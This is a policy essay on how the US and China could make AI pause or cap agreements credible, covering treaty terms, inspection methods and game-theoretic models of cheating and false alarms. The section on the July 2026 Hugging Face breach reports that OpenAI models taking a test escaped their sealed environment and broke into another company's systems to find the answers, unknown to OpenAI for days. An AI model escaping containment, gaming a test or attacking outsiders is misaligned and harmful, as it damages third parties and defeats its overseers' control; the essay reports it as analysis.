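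The Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably a better model for AI. It required ratification by the US, Britain, the Soviet Union and any 40 other states, so it could take effect in 1970 even though France and China did not join until 1992. An AI treaty could likewise require ratification by the US, China and a modest number of other states. A threshold based on shares of computing power, like the Kyoto Protocol's threshold for shares of emissions, would be riskier. If the US had 70 per cent of the world's AI chips and China had 15 per cent, a treaty that required its members to hold 80 per cent could start without China, the state whose restraint the US cares about most.

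### What the AI proposals would require

The people who have drafted terms for international AI agreements agree that the US and China are indispensable, but differ on what the two countries would have to do and how they could leave. The mildest proposal is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, drafted a full treaty to stop anyone building AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how a limit on AI should end and works through an example. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a deal called Plan A as a scenario.

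| Proposal | Who must join | What then binds them | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | The US and China, for it to be effective | Audits of large models, and a pause if a model poses unacceptable risk | No end date or notice period |
| Draft superintelligence agreement | The US and China, which would govern it, and in time nearly every state | A ban on large training runs and on research towards superintelligence | No end date; 12 months' notice to leave |
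| Finke's example | NATO members and China | A cap on training computation | After five years, or seven if the members agree; four months' notice to leave |
| Plan A | The US and China, with other major powers | A slowdown under inspection, with all AI research made public | The slowdown lasts until the world builds superintelligence in 2040 |

Scholefield and colleagues describe a membership condition but don't say that the treaty starts only once it is met. A government that ratified early could therefore be bound by the treaty while its rival was still deciding. One sentence would fix this, such as "This treaty takes effect thirty days after both the US and China have ratified it."

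Under their treaty, a pause would also begin only if the national AI safety institutes found a model too risky. This condition would probably affect American companies first, because they are ahead, by about seven months in Finke's estimate. If an American model failed the test in January, a Chinese one might not reach the same level until August, and Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. The two countries could avoid this by agreeing that both would pause if either country's model were found too risky.

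Each country might also end up judging its own developers. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so members would have to accept each other's results. At the time of their paper, China had no official national institute, but five Chinese bodies together did similar work.

### A halt that is hard to leave

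The draft superintelligence agreement would ban every training run above 10²⁴ operations without waiting for evidence about a particular model, because Scher and colleagues think nobody can tell in advance where the danger begins. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that many operations to train its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

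The US and China would be the first members of an executive council that acts only by consensus. This protects each from rules the other might write. It would also let either block an inspection on its own territory, because the council has to approve inspections of suspected sites. The draft partly gets round this by having each country gather its own intelligence. It also allows any member to take "protective actions" against a state trying to build superintelligence, up to sabotage and military strikes on its data centres. The council would review such actions, but a council member that had taken one could presumably veto a finding against itself.

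A member could leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During those months it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and afterwards it could still face protective actions. So if China broke the agreement, the US could not simply resume training large models, which most reciprocal pledges would allow. This makes sense if superintelligence built by anyone would probably kill everyone, as Scher and colleagues fear, because a second country training large models would only add to the danger. A government that wants to win a race to build advanced AI would refuse to join, because the clause would keep it from quickly resuming development if a rival cheated.

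Finke's example is much easier to leave. The members would cap training computation for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for raising the cap. If the members couldn't agree, they could extend the cap for two years or let the agreement end. A member facing extraordinary events could withdraw on four months' notice. Finke chose four months because no one has built a frontier data centre faster, so members could respond in time if an outsider began to catch up. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

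The two designs differ in which government can decide whether the limits continue. In Scher and colleagues' draft, both countries must consent to loosen the limits, so the more worried government can keep the halt in place. Finke's example has a cap that ends after five years unless the countries agree to extend it, which lets the less worried government end it then. A reluctant state is more likely to sign a cap that expires, because it knows the most it can lose. But Finke warns that if developers expected the cap to expire, they would use the time before then to prepare to expand.

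A cap on computation alone also becomes weaker over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, each year, better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third of what it was. If that continued under Finke's cap, then after five years a training run of the permitted size would achieve as much as a run 243 times larger would have when the cap began. The trend might slow, because developers need computing power to test new methods. Finke accepts that his cap would not pause AI development. Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better methods, but compliance with that ban is far harder to check. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the plan, Scher (2025) called this one of the plan's weak points.

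Past treaties offer little guidance on when a treaty should end. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none with a clause defining when the treaty would have achieved its purpose and would lapse. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, notice from one member ended the treaty for all of them. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits expired two years later.

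### Plan A and the price of openness

Plan A, proposed in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), would let AI development continue under joint supervision. In the scenario, the US and China make a deal in 2029, publish all AI research, and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They present the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast.

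The countries would also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which each could destroy the other's computing hardware. A country that broke the deal would risk losing the chips it needed to benefit from breaking it. A false accusation could be very harmful, as with any automatic punishment.

Publishing all research would make it harder for either side to hide a breakthrough, but it would help China more than the US, which is ahead. China would receive American methods worth several months of work. An American government that expected to win a race would see this as a concession to a rival. The trade would appeal only to a government that believed, as the AI Futures Project does, that no one can win safely.

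### Countries that stay outside

France began testing nuclear weapons during the 1958–61 testing moratorium, and a US–China AI treaty would likewise leave other countries free to develop AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. A treaty could therefore start with only the US and China, but other countries would have to join for it to last for decades.

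A later post by MIRI proposes rewards and penalties to persuade other countries to join. Members would get access to shared computing clusters for safe uses. Outsiders would lose access to advanced chips, which very few companies can make, and would face import bans on their AI services. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with non-members in a similar way. Barrett credits those restrictions with much of the treaty's success, because staying out became more expensive as more countries joined.

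The Montreal Protocol required much less than an AI halt would, however. In his talk, Scher compared a market of about $10 billion for the chemicals it banned with the $4 trillion stock-market value of the chip designer Nvidia. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets a year's sales against a company's total value, but an AI halt would clearly meet far stronger commercial opposition.

### Stopping before the talks

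The AI Futures Project proposes a pause that wouldn't depend on China signing an agreement first. On 1 December 2026, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called for the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate Plan A or the superintelligence agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

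Lifland wants the pause partly to gain time and partly to show China that the US is serious. A pause would probably show this better than signing a treaty that starts only when rivals join, because a government that expects its rival to refuse can sign without giving anything up. A leader that pauses gives up some of its lead, which a government bent on winning would be least willing to lose. A pause would also answer the complaint on Chinese state television that the US should first prove that its rules bind its own companies.

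The proposal is a reply to Amodei, whose three-step plan relies on staying ahead of China. Amodei wrote that pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable", and that AI companies could build AI safely. He and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small, and the American lead is much shorter than that. If Amodei is right that a shorter domestic slowdown is enough, the US has less need of a deal and less reason to risk its lead to get one.

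The Soviet Union's unilateral halt to nuclear testing in 1985 is a warning, because it won Gorbachev little except better scientific contacts. Chinese leaders might not want an AI deal on any terms that Washington could accept. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (September 2026), Campbell judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely, but he saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst risks.

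China could also gain by drawing out negotiations. If the US had a seven-month lead and paused for three months while Chinese developers kept working at the same speed, its lead would shrink to about four months. Chinese negotiators could ask for another meeting without refusing anything, and Washington would have to decide whether they "seemed determined to race".

A time limit would reduce this risk. The US could pause for 90 days whatever China did, then extend the pause a month at a time as long as China paused too. The US would lose at most three months if China did nothing, and Chinese negotiators would know how long they had. During the same period, the US could ratify a treaty that would take effect once both countries had ratified it, so that China could make the pause lasting by ratifying it too.

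### Turning "we would stop" into an offer

Some company leaders already talk as if they would accept a shared slowdown. Finke reports that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. In the November essay that Lifland was answering, Amodei wrote that he believes safe AI is possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Scher and colleagues report that in late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

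None of these statements is an offer that another state could accept. Amodei's sentence comes closest to a promise, but it depends on what he believes, so no action by a competitor or China would trigger it. Bessent said "We can't pause" but never said what the US would do if China paused. The table uses invented terms to turn a vague promise, "we would stop if everyone else did", into one that another government could accept.

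| Question | Vague promise | Offer that China could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to join? | Everyone else | China and any ten other states |
| What stops? | Unclear | Training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and experiments that use more than a set amount of computing power |
| How does China accept? | Unclear | It ratifies the same text and deposits it with a neutral government, such as Switzerland |
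| When does it start? | Unclear | Thirty days after the last required ratification |
| How long is the offer open? | Unclear | Until 30 June 2027 |
| How does it end? | Whenever the speaker likes | After two years unless both renew it, or on four months' notice |

The effect of a pause depends on which work stops. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks but continued its other research. Lifland estimates that this would delay dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. If rival governments agreed to "stop training" on those terms, the agreement would restrain each of them very little.

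A company can't make this offer to China by itself, because it has no power over its competitors. But American companies could sign a pledge that starts once enough of them have joined. Suppose five companies have 35, 25, 20, 12 and 8 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI. If the pledge starts only when companies with 90 per cent of that computing power have joined, any of the four largest can block it. If the threshold is 75 per cent, only the largest can block it, but up to a quarter of the computing power could stay outside. Anthropic's current policy ties its most ambitious measures to the conduct of every highly capable competitor, so any one of them can block those measures.

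Such a pledge would still leave out Chinese developers, and its signatories might face antitrust complaints for agreeing to hold back products. Congress could deal with both problems by writing the pledge into a law that covers every American developer and takes effect when China ratifies matching limits. The law would be easier to pass with the companies already signed on to the pledge, since lawmakers could no longer assume the industry would fight the limits.

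## Deciding whether a rival has kept its side

An American offer to cap training runs at 10²⁶ operations if China does the same sets a precise limit, but someone still has to check whether training runs in Chinese data centres stay under it. Missing a real breach lets China get ahead, while reporting a false one can end a cap that both countries were keeping.

### What an AI trigger could measure

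The table lists five facts that a trigger could depend on, and how each could mislead.

| Trigger | What an outsider can check | How a breach could go unseen | How an honest country could look guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for training | Electricity use and records at declared sites | A developer splits one large run across many small sites | A data centre serving customers looks as busy as one training a model |
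| Number of chips | Sales, shipments and counts by inspectors | Smugglers bring in chips that nobody declares | Broken or resold chips go missing from the count |
| Results of model tests | Scores, if the developer allows access | The developer submits a weaker model | A model does well on a written biology test but can't help anyone in a laboratory |
| Release dates | Public announcements | A developer keeps its best model for its own use | A company releases a model that it trained before the deal |
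| Laws passed | The published text | Officials don't enforce the law | Companies have stopped, but the legislature is slow to act |

Laws and release dates are the easiest to check, but they reveal the least about what a rival can do. Computing power is a better indicator of danger, but the same amount produces more capable models as algorithms improve. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a permitted training run of 10²⁶ operations two years into a deal would achieve as much as a run nine times as large at the start. The US might then see a Chinese model that seemed far too capable to have been trained within the cap and suspect a secret run, even though China had obeyed the rule.

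Governments make these promises, but in the US private companies train the models. A company could exceed the cap without telling the government, or hold back more than the government has promised. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out both voluntary steps by Anthropic and laws he would like to see. If Chinese officials mistook the voluntary steps for American policy, they might think the US had broken its promise when Anthropic stopped taking them.

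### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack run "end to end" by an autonomous AI agent system. The company had told law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had been taking a test in a sealed computing environment, found a way out, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

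Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI learned what its agent was doing only after the FBI had heard about the attack. OpenAI and Hugging Face also gave different accounts of how the agent got in. OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset.

If the victim had been a Chinese company, and the US and China had been six months into a pause, Beijing would have seen an expert attack on a Chinese target. If it had traced the attack to OpenAI, it would also have found an American model more capable than any OpenAI had released. It could easily have concluded that the US was attacking China and had broken the pause. If Chinese officials had asked on 17 July whether an American company was responsible, an honest American official could only have said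 that he didn't know. That answer wouldn't have reassured them, because a dishonest official would have given it too.

A treaty would have to allow for more accidents like this. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Hugging Face's defence against the attack also shows why it is hard to tell which country has a given ability. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) reports that Hugging Face then turned to GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM 5.2 is an *open-weight* model, meaning its developer has published the trained model for anyone to download, run and modify. If a Chinese company published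 such a model during a pause, American developers could build on it without a large training run of their own. An inspector who found a surprisingly strong model in the US might then wrongly conclude that it had been trained there. The Chinese government also could not recall the model if it later proved dangerous.

### What an alarm is worth

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the times that it raises an alarm. Suppose that 5 per cent of rivals cheat, that inspectors catch 90 per cent of those who do, and that they wrongly accuse 10 per cent of those who don't. Out of 1,000 rivals:

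| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Honest | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32 per cent, are for rivals that are cheating. The absence of an alarm is much more reliable, since fewer than 1 per cent of the rivals that trigger no alarm are cheating.

Catching every case of cheating would raise the share of correct alarms only from 32 to 34 per cent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10 to 1 per cent would raise it to 83 per cent. Adding a separate method with the same error rates would help almost as much. When both methods raise an alarm, the chance that the rival is cheating is 81 per cent, provided the two methods don't share the same source of error.

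What a government concludes from an alarm also depends on what it believed beforehand. A government that already thought its rival 50 per cent likely to be cheating would raise that estimate to 90 per cent after the same alarm. Two governments with the same instruments and readings could therefore sincerely disagree about whether to leave a deal.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with each inspection report. If inspectors report every quarter and accuse an honest country 10 per cent of the time, the country has a 34 per cent chance of being accused at least once within a year and a 57 per cent chance within two. An agreement that ended at the first alarm probably wouldn't last two years, even if nobody cheated.

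### When two countries copy each other

The simplest way to enforce a reciprocal promise is tit for tat, in which each country copies the other's last move. Two countries that start with restraint would cooperate forever if neither made a mistake. But one of them might occasionally race by accident, perhaps because a company starts a forbidden training run without permission.

Suppose countries A and B each copy what the other did the month before. If A races by mistake in March, B races in April. A holds back in April because B did in March, then races in May because B raced in April. They keep taking turns racing until one of them makes another mistake. If the country due to race holds back by mistake, both return to restraint, but if the country due to hold back races by mistake, both race until another mistake.

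These two kinds of mistake are equally likely, so over a long game the countries spend a quarter of the time in joint restraint, half taking turns to race and a quarter in a joint race. Each country therefore holds back half the time. Making mistakes rarer doesn't change this, because it only makes every phase last longer. With the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma (5 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 1 for a joint race and 0 for restraint alone), each country's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.25.

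*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares ways to keep a mistake from setting off endless retaliation. One is *generosity*, which means sometimes letting a defection go unpunished. If each country forgives a third of the time, a mistake leads to two rounds of retaliation on average. If each forgives a tenth of the time, it leads to nine.

Generosity makes deliberate cheating more rewarding. If a country forgives a third of the time, a rival that always races gets 5 in a third of the rounds and 1 in the rest, an average of 2.33. That is still less than the 3 it would get by keeping its word. If the country forgave half the time, the rival would average 3 and do just as well by cheating. A rival that cheats only occasionally is harder to deter. It gains 2 in the round when it cheats and loses 3 in the next if the other side retaliates, so it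 gains on average whenever the other side forgives more than a third of the time. Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, found the same conflict in a comparison of several strategies. The most forgiving generally did best when mistakes were common, but they were also easier to exploit.

A *contrite* player forgives only retaliation that it has provoked. If A races by mistake in March, B retaliates in April. A holds back in April and, because it accepts the retaliation, holds back again in May. B also holds back in May because A did in April, so the retaliation ends. A deliberate cheat gains almost nothing from a contrite rival, which still retaliates in full when it has done nothing wrong. Wu and Axelrod found that generosity works well against players who haven't adapted to mistakes, and that contrition does even better when the other players have adapted.

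A strategy called Pavlov changes its move whenever the last payoff was low. It works poorly against a rival that always races, because it switches back and forth between restraint and racing. The rival then gets an average payoff of 3 and has no reason to stop.

Contrition depends on the guilty side knowing that it broke the agreement. OpenAI's agents really did attack Hugging Face, so the company could find out and admit it. But if B misreads its instruments and retaliates against an honest A, A has no breach to admit. It sees B's retaliation as an unprovoked breach and retaliates too, and the two are soon alternating retaliation again. Contrition therefore remedies accidental breaches, while false alarms call for some generosity or better evidence.

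### How long a breach can go unnoticed

Better evidence usually takes time to gather, and a country that is cheating benefits from every month of delay. Suppose a country secretly races for *k* periods before its rival finds out, and both race from then on. Let *T* be the payoff from racing while the other side holds back, *R* the payoff from joint restraint, and *P* the payoff from a joint race. Each period's payoff counts δ times as much as the one before.

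A country that keeps its word gets *R* in every period, which is worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat gets *T* for the first *k* periods and *P* from then on, which is worth

[*T*(1 − δ^*k*) + *P*δ^*k*] / (1 − δ).

Honesty is at least as good if *R* ≥ *T* − (*T* − *P*)δ^*k*, or

δ^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or one half. If δ is 0.9, then δ^6 is 0.53 and δ^7 is 0.48, so cooperation holds only if cheating is discovered within six periods. Keeping the promise is worth 30 in total, compared with 28.7 for cheating for six periods before discovery and 30.9 for cheating for seven.

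The limit is sensitive to the assumptions. It rises from six periods to 13 if δ is 0.95 and falls to three if δ is 0.8, as it might be for a government that thinks the race will soon end. It falls to two if the payoff from racing alone is 9 instead of 5 because a lead is more likely to be decisive.

If each period is a month, quarterly inspections use up the allowance quickly. A secret run that starts just after one inspection could go unnoticed for three months. If the inspectors then wait for the next quarterly report to confirm the alarm, six months will have passed. Waiting makes the accusation more reliable, but with these payoffs the deal holds only if the inspectors wait no more than once.

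### A model in which the time runs out

The allowance is fixed in that calculation, but Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that the allowance would shrink every month during an AI pause, even if both countries kept their word. Chip factories and builders would keep working, so either country could advance faster if it later decided to cheat.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Computing power doubles every six months, but quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so each country's research capacity doubles once a year. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through *diffusion*, the spread of ideas from the leader. In his baseline, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first.

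His first two propositions concern a leader that acts alone. If the leader halts, diffusion fades as the gap closes because there is less left to copy, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. A leader that slows without halting can stay ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the baseline, that takes less than 1 per cent of the leader's computing power, but such a lead leaves almost no time to respond to anything.

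In Gan's model of an agreement, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a joint pause, 1.0 from a race, 3.2 from a secret advance that the other side doesn't answer in time, and 0.6 from waiting while the other side advances. A country that finds its rival cheating will restart its own programme, because racing (1.0) is better than waiting (0.6), so its threat to restart is credible. A country considering cheating therefore compares 2.5 for honesty with a gamble that yields 3.2 if it isn't caught in time and 1.0 if it is. It stays honest if the chance of being caught in time is at least 0.7/2.2, just under a third.

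Neither country will pay more for inspections than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. As the follower's catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have less time to find a breach, so they have to look harder and inspections cost more.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of the pause after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
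| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the deal stops being worthwhile between months 18 and 24. Gan puts the point at month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up, but this date depends heavily on the inputs. Plan A includes a five-year pause.

| Change from the baseline | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
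| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8, the end of the period the model covers |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

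The last row is worrying for the US and China, because a follower still six months behind but with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months. The closer the rivals are, the less time each has to respond. Halving the cost of inspections could make 4.4 months enough, since a window of about 3.5 months would then suffice. Gan's fifth proposition covers ways to lengthen the follower's catch-up time. Cutting either the follower's own research or diffusion by 10 per cent adds roughly 0.6 months. Chip controls and better research security could both help, but a country that wanted China to sign would have to weigh that benefit against the offence they cause.

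The shrinking window is a more reliable result than any of these dates. Gan writes that he had no evidence to guide some of the values behind his payoffs. When he replaces his assumed risks with the much higher ones from the scenario he is testing, a race looks so dangerous at first that the leader would rather tolerate a breach than restart. The leader's threat to restart isn't credible until month 6.1, and the deal can then hold only until month 10.4. Gan also assumes that the follower wins something important by passing the paused leader. But in his simulation, a leader that paused for all 36 months while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

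Deterrence in this model makes cheating not worth the risk, but about two-thirds of the rivals who tried anyway would succeed. By Gan's formula, limiting their chance of success to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, and more than three times as much as either country would pay for.

He also assumes that every finding is true, but accepts that false findings could make agreement harder. If more intense monitoring also produced more false alarms, these would be most frequent late in the pause, when the countries had the least time to check them.

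### What inspectors could check

Detection at declared sites could take very little time compared with an allowance of six months. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a method that looks for the regular rhythm of a training run in a data centre's electricity use, and reports that it catches most disguised runs within a day. The best disguise escaped detection within a day about one time in seven, but it needed 93 per cent more computing power to produce an equally good model.

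Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe other ways to check a cap. A data centre could keep a register of everything its chips do. Inspectors would repeat some of the work on computers that both sides trusted, then confirm that too little computing time was left over for a forbidden run. Another approach would limit the connections between groups of chips so that they could answer customers' questions but not train a large model together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes tapping a cluster's network cables to record traffic for later checks.

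Scher and Thiergart would start tracking chips at the factories, because few companies make advanced chips, and then follow them with inspections and cameras. A chip's response time to servers in known places could also show roughly where it is, unless somebody extracted its secret key and faked the response. Secure hardware could confirm that the model being tested is the one in use. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, and calls this the key step for making commitments verifiable. Whistleblowers could help with almost any trigger. Most of the technical methods in Scher and Thiergart's report would need years of development, but they think physical access could often replace these methods.

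None of this would reveal an undeclared data centre. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), outsiders could usually find sites with the equivalent of about 10,000 or more Nvidia H100 chips if the owners didn't try to hide them. If the owners did try, nobody could rule out hidden sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a site with 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in about a month, and one with 10,000 would take about ten months. A cap at 10²⁷ operations would be safer against the smaller site, which would need about eight years to reach it, but the larger site would still reach it in under ten months.

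A limit on research into better algorithms is even harder to check, because much of the work needs few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, some aimed at secret projects and others at declared laboratories and chips. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) divides the options into those a country can use without its rival's cooperation and those that require it. Hidden sites are the main reason to maintain the first kind, because a state that is cheating won't open them to inspectors.

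### Soviet tests that looked too large

The long argument over whether the Soviet Union was breaking the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests came largely from a measurement error. American experts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded far away, using a formula based on explosions at the American site in Nevada. But the rock deep under Nevada weakens those waves more than the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan does, so the formula made tests there look bigger than they were.

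A small error in seismic magnitude causes a large error in the estimated yield. Suppose magnitude rises by 0.8 for each tenfold increase in yield. If the rock at the Kazakh test site adds 0.24 to the magnitude and the formula doesn't correct for this, a legal 150-kiloton test will be estimated at 300 kilotons and appear to be illegal.

Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed this kind of mistake for inflated estimates and "incorrect claims of Soviet cheating". The Carter administration had begun to correct for it in 1977, but critics thought the correction was political. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complained that tests once estimated at about 300 kilotons had suddenly become legal, and that within a year the Soviets again seemed to be testing at twice the limit. In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that some Soviet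 tests were likely violations, though his report acknowledged ambiguities in the evidence.

The critics' worry was reasonable, because a government that wants to save a treaty may be too ready to explain away a breach. But other measurements supported the correction. Estimates from surface waves, which travel along the Earth's outer layers, put the seven largest Soviet explosions of 1976–82 at nearly the same size, close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect from a country testing up to the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, concluded in 1988 that the estimates were consistent with Soviet compliance.

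The Soviet tests set off repeated alarms, but the later ones added little evidence of cheating because every estimate used the same formula and shared its error. A second alarm raises the chance of cheating from 32 to 81 per cent only if it comes from a method that could have been right when the first was wrong.

In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, using instruments placed close to the bomb. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these measurements with leading to the ratification of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in December 1990.

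The United States overestimated the size of some Soviet nuclear tests because it used a formula based on explosions in Nevada, and AI inspectors could easily make a similar mistake. If Chinese chips used twice as much electricity per operation as American ones, inspectors who estimated the size of training runs from electricity use, with a formula based on American data centres, would think a legal Chinese run was twice its real size. The two countries could guard against this by running a training job of known size in each other's data centres before a cap took effect.

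### Rules to agree before the first alarm

A cap needs an explicit tolerance. Suppose that 95 per cent of estimates fall within a factor of two of the truth, with errors equally likely in either direction. A country that trains exactly at the cap will then appear to exceed it half the time. If inspectors ignore estimates below twice the cap, they will wrongly flag that country only 2.5 per cent of the time, but they will miss about seven in eight breaches that exceed the cap by a third. The sensible response is to set the cap well below the level that both sides fear, so that a breach within the tolerance does little harm. The 150-kiloton treaty had a different kind of tolerance, an understanding between the two governments that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

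The accused country should also have a chance to explain before its rival is released from the deal. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing have discussed could carry the first message. The agreement could hold a government responsible for a private company's accident only if the government failed to stop the company and report the accident within, say, 14 days of learning about it. That rule would have excused Washington for OpenAI's five days of silence. It would also prevent a government from cheating through a company indefinitely while claiming ignorance.

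The response should then grow with the evidence, as in these invented terms:

| Evidence | What the other country may do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm above the tolerance | Demand an explanation and a visit | 14 days |
| A second alarm from a different method, or a refused visit | Carry out one training run as large as the suspected one | 45 days |
| A confirmed breach that the accused country hasn't repaired | Leave the agreement | 90 days |

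The table uses "may" because a government should be free to overlook a breach, as Eisenhower did in the first week of the 1958 test moratorium. If an accusation turns out to be false, the middle step limits the damage to one extra run by the accuser, and the pause can continue.

Allowing time for a response shortens the period in which a pause can hold. By Gan's figures, a three-month delay between a finding and a full restart would cut that period from 18.9 months to about seven. Gan suggests that a long agreement could use a detection standard that tightens over time. The deadlines for a response could shorten in the same way. The agreement could also require the accused country to shut down the suspected site at the first alarm. An honest country would lose a couple of weeks' work there, while a cheating country would have to either stop its secret run or refuse, and a refusal would let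 its rival move to the second step at once.

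## Paired American and Chinese statements on AI

Since 2024, the US and China have made *mirrored declarations*, similar statements that two governments issue at about the same time, with neither statement legally dependent on the other. They have not agreed on anything as detailed as a deadline for answering an alarm. It helps to judge each pair of declarations by whether the two governments promised the same thing, whether either promise depended on the other, whether anyone could see a breach, and whether either government then acted differently.

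### Human control of nuclear weapons

At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments' accounts of the meeting included this point in nearly the same words.

The American and Chinese promises to keep humans in charge of missile launches did not depend on each other. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, argue that the two sides negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but not whether each would follow it. Each had its own reasons to keep humans in charge. A government that lets a computer launch its missiles mainly endangers itself, so if China did so, the US would have no reason to copy it.

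A breach would be almost impossible to detect, because the software that runs a nuclear arsenal is among a state's best-kept secrets. The 2024 statement also draws only the outermost red line, which leaves a lot of room for AI. If an AI system tells a president that it is 97 per cent sure missiles are on their way, recommends a counterattack, and leaves ten minutes to decide, the promise still holds because a human makes the decision, even though the assessment and the recommendation came from the machine. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, and wants the two countries to identify red lines that both can accept.

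There is no public sign that either government changed its conduct. The US had adopted the same policy in its 2022 nuclear posture review, and American officials had been urging China to match it. China's agreement to state the policy publicly was a modest diplomatic success, but Beijing gave up nothing that outsiders know of, so the statement was weak evidence of its intentions.

### An agreement to talk

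Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, and the US and Chinese governments reached an agreement on AI that neither included in its main account of the summit. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, soybeans, beef and poultry but doesn't mention AI. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) doesn't mention it either, though it includes tourism and ping-pong.

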